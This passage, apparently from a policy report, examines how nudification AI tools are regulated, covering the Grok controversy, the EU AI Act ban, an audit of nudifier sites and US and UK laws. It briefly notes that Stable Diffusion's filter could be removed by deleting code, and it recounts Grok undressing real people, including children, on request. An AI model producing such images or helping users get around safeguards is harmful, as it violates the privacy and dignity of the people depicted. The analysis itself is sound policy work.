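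The same levels limit how many people may use the model, and only members of the team named in the application can join. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. These rules should make it harder to lend an account to a friend. But Anthropic relies partly on organisations to be truthful about having the required controls, and an authorised employee could still misuse the model or pass on its answers.

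None of these checks applies to open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account. When OpenAI launched its programme, it said that many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos at a particular task, criminals have no reason to apply for access to Mythos for that task, though honest researchers who apply must still prove their identity.

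Vetting can therefore give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, which is why OpenAI's decision to give defenders free credits makes sense. The value of that head start depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up and how quickly software companies fix what the defenders find.

Vetting buyers can fail when they can get the same weapons nearby without being vetted. Mexico's citizens need permission to buy a gun and have only one shop to buy it from, but the cartels get theirs from across the border.

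## Bans on AI nudification tools

Vetting is useful when many people have a good reason to want a dangerous capability, but very few have a good reason to use a nudification tool. The victims are mostly women and girls, and many find out only after classmates or colleagues have seen the picture. Such a tool does more harm than good under the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, so a total ban should be easy to justify.

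General image models make it harder to decide what a ban should cover. A model that can change a winter coat into a summer dress has learned how clothes hang and what bodies look like, so it can often remove the dress too unless its developer prevents this. Shops, designers and families use these models for harmless pictures. A ban on dedicated nudification tools would not cover general models, but extending it to every model that can undress someone in a photo would cover most photo editors.

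### The Grok controversy

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of strangers on request and post the results publicly. According to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, Grok put people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed them. Musk joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". He later warned that people who misused Grok would face consequences.

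In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The company first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Within a week it said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes.

Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Victims have sued xAI for producing the images, blaming the company for what Grok was able to do. In July, xAI sued one of its users for what that user did with Grok.

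### What the EU prohibits

The EU responded by adding nudification to the AI Act's list of banned practices. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of the ban, which covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent. Both bans apply only in three situations.

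| Who | When the law applies | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (the company that offers the system) | Making such material is the system's intended purpose | Intent |
| Provider | Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and reasonable safeguards are missing | Capability, and what the provider did about it |
| Deployer (a person or organisation using the system) | The deployer uses it for the purpose of making such material | Intent |

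The intent of a nudification tool's provider is unusually easy to prove. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its instructions and advertising, so a screenshot of a website that offers to undress people may be enough to prove it.

The second test starts with capability. The system's design, training or features must make the forbidden images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and a user must be able to get them without significant technical modification. A result that nobody can repeat doesn't count. But the provider breaks the law only if it also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban shouldn't prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company may build a model that could undress people, but it can't sell the model without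 such safeguards.

The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and letting victims report misuse. Companies have to keep up with the state of the art, so legislators won't need to rewrite the rule whenever filters improve. But a small company may struggle to tell whether its filter is good enough. The European Commission has published draft guidelines, but the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban took effect.

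The law and its preamble are also in some tension. The law calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the preamble accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, and neither gives a numerical threshold. If users ask a popular model for such images a million times and it refuses 99.9% of the time, it still produces 1,000 of them. A victim could argue that the filter isn't reliable, and the company could argue that it has reduced the danger enough.

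### What the ban leaves out

The ban doesn't cover cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, or partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It also permits minor edits to an existing nude photo, such as brightening it, and medical images made with the patient's consent. According to the preamble, these limits are meant to protect freedom of expression.

This ban would not prohibit many of the pictures that made Grok notorious, because a bikini normally covers the intimate parts that the regulation lists. A company could obey it and still let users edit photos of strangers to show them in bikinis. Other laws, including those on privacy and data protection, might help the victims.

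The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make the forbidden images seems too broad. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate for his own amusement probably isn't a deployer, though a photographer who makes one of a client for a commercial website is. The boy's liability depends mainly on his country's criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing such deepfakes with the public.

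Private users' intent causes most of the harm, but in practice the new ban mainly regulates suppliers.

### Four products under the test

The table applies the EU's test for providers to four versions of the technology. The last column is a prediction, since no court has yet interpreted the ban.

| Product | Intended for the forbidden images? | Foreseeable result without adequate safeguards? | Likely outcome |
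|---|---|---|---|
| Website that offers to undress anyone | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |
| Same website with a consent checkbox | The owner can dispute it | Yes | Prohibited |
| General image model with good filters | No | No | Legal |
| Open-weight image model | Usually not | Depends on how easily users can remove the safeguards | Unclear |

The first website is simple. Its advertising gives away its purpose, and an authority doesn't have to find a particular victim.

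If the owner adds a box that users must tick to confirm that the person in the photo has agreed, he can argue that his site is intended for consensual images, which the law allows. But under the preamble, a system intended for intimate images of real people should have a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A checkbox records only what the uploader says, and the uploader may have a reason to lie. The site would therefore probably fail the second test even if it passed the first.

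The checkbox is a design-around similar to taking the slogan off a zombie knife. A site could instead require the person in the photo to take a live selfie and approve each image. That might be legal, but the site would presumably lose most of its customers.

A general image model is legal as long as its safeguards are adequate, even after someone gets past them for the first time. But if users start sharing a way around them, the company has to block it. This should be manageable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can change the filter overnight and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

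Open-weight models are the hardest case. The AI Act distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which includes the model and whatever else people need to use it, such as an interface. The new ban covers systems, so a developer who publishes only weights could argue that the ban doesn't apply to them. Somebody who builds a website around those weights is clearly providing a system.

Releasing a complete program under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from the AI Act's prohibitions. Whether they apply then depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a few lines of code, as users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could do to switch off its filter, hardly seems significant, but retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs might be.

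Removing nudity from the training data would be a stronger safeguard than a filter that users can delete, but it would probably be easier to undo than removing dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues thought that attackers trying to retrain a model might struggle to find good text about making weapons, but nude photographs are easy to find. The developer also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system.

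### Who enforces the ban

National authorities will enforce most of the ban. The Commission's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. So the AI Office would probably handle Grok, while a national authority would handle a website that relies on another company's model. Victims can complain to these authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

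The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A nudification site with a turnover of €3 million a year could be fined at most €210,000, which is less than a month's sales. If the authority can find the site's owner, an order to withdraw the tool from the market would hurt them much more than the fine.

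The Commission also sent formal questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day. It sent them under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The platforms must explain how nudification apps might reach people through their services and what they have done about it. The questions don't mean the Commission has found any of the platforms at fault.

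### An audit on the first day

On the morning the EU's ban took effect, the news site Indicator checked the ten most-visited nudification websites. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine were still accessible in both Germany and Italy. Many could also turn a photo into a sexually explicit video. The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of the more than 38 million they received worldwide.

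The sites' main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Indicator tested ten sites for stronger safeguards by uploading a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

This is good evidence that the sites weren't asking for proof of consent before they processed a photo, since the person pictured didn't exist and couldn't have given it. It also shows that undressing an unknown adult was a normal, reproducible function of at least six of the sites.

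The test can't prove that any site broke the law, because it used AI-generated faces and the ban protects identifiable real people. An owner could claim that his software recognises AI-generated faces and lets only those through. That is hard to believe when a site relies on checkboxes, but an outsider can't rule it out. Testing with a stranger's photo would settle the question, but it would also create the kind of image the law is meant to prevent.

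Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or legally protecting tests that use real pictures donated for the purpose. The second idea seems promising. If a tester can upload a volunteer's photo and get a nude image without the site contacting the volunteer, the site has no reliable check for consent, even though the volunteer privately agreed to the test.

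A test on the first day also can't show how well the ban will work, because authorities had only just gained the power to act and the October visits came before the ban. The audit is more useful as a baseline. If Indicator repeats it in a year, the number of visits will be more informative than the number of sites still online, because users can move from a closed site to a new one. Website traffic will still exclude tools downloaded from app stores, where the Commission says people often get them.

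### American laws on publication and tools

The main American federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, targets publication instead of tools. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of a real person without consent, including a realistic fake. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children.

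Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a valid request. In a notice republished by Hays Post (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, reminding them to comply.

This approach avoids most of the problems with definitions. It applies equally to a picture made with Grok, an open-weight model or ordinary photo-editing software, and nobody has to decide how good a company's safeguards are. But the duty to remove an image begins only after somebody has published it and the victim has found it. In a school, 48 hours is long enough for everyone to see the picture and save a copy. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

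Minnesota has gone further than the federal government and banned the technology. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes a law, in force from 1 August 2026, against tools that generate a realistic "intimate part" that wasn't in the original image. This definition concerns what the software does to the picture, so it is much closer to a pure capability test than the EU's. The penalty is $500,000 for each violation.

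xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. Masnick agrees, although he has no sympathy for nudification apps or for Musk. He calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks that legislators hurried to punish a bad product without drafting the ban properly.

In September, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, which wants to protect the public from sexualised images. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that officials could fine companies while the case continued. But xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing. The judge relied mainly on that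 delay, so his decision gave little indication of whether the law is constitutional.

Officials had that power for only about four weeks. An appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban by 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

In an American court, the EU's ban might be more likely than Minnesota's to survive a claim that it restricts too much speech, because it protects only identifiable people, allows consensual images and excuses companies with adequate safeguards. These limits also make the ban harder to enforce, since an authority has to assess a company's safeguards as well as the image.

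### Britain's separate offences

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Creating one without consent, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since February 2026. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the 2026 offence covers people who make an image but never show it to anyone. It also clearly applies to private users, unlike the EU's ban.

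During the Grok controversy, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would also use the Crime and Policing Bill, now law, to make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed to create such images. The same law deals with AI tools for making child sexual abuse material.

An offence based on what a tool is *designed* to do, like the one in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, works much better against a website that advertises nudification than against a general-purpose product such as Grok. The EU's second test is meant for products like Grok. For these products, Britain relies instead on its online safety law, which lets Ofcom fine platforms that don't deal properly with illegal content, and on the offences for individual users.

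It is too early to judge the British and European rules on tools by their results. Both are also hard to enforce against owners of nudification sites who are anonymous and live abroad.

### Lawsuits, hosts and payment companies

Before any of these bans, campaigners, prosecutors and journalists tried to shut down nudification tools in other ways. In 2019 the maker of DeepNude withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but other people soon circulated copies.

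Lawsuits have closed some websites. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By the following summer, ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California. One company settled for $100,000 and agreed to stop.

The sites' total traffic suggests that customers moved to other sites. Those 16 sites had about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and the sites in Indicator's audit had more than 38 million in October 2026. The two lists are different, so the figures can't show how fast the market grew, but nothing in them suggests that it shrank.

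Companies that provide services to a website can act faster than a court. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed permanently in May 2025, saying a critical service provider had withdrawn its service. That month Civitai, where people share add-ons for open-weight image models, banned content depicting real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Civitai's ban is especially relevant because open-weight models are otherwise hard to regulate. The add-ons were still legal to possess, and people could share them elsewhere, but they had lost a large and convenient place to find them.

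In January 2026 a campaign group reported dozens of nudification apps in the Apple and Google app stores, and both companies then removed many of them. Their rules already prohibited such apps, so enforcing those rules evidently requires continued checks.

None of these episodes has a proper comparison group, and several kinds of pressure often arrived together. Grok's restrictions, for example, followed bad publicity, national blocks and the threat of fines within about two weeks. Still, the companies that gave way quickly had other business to protect. A large developer or an app store has a known address, many legitimate customers and a reputation, while an anonymous site can reopen under a new name.

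This suggests that the EU's two tests for providers, intent and the quality of safeguards, will work against different kinds of provider. Intent is easy to prove against a dedicated nudification site, but the authority may never collect the fine. It is harder to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but a company such as xAI has good reasons to improve them once a regulator asks.

Mantzarlis found that the dedicated sites still rely on Google and on Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online. Both companies have more to lose than the sites do. Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. At least two sites sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A European authority may be able to persuade Cloudflare to stop serving a site, but it can't remove Qwen from the computers of people who have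 already downloaded it.
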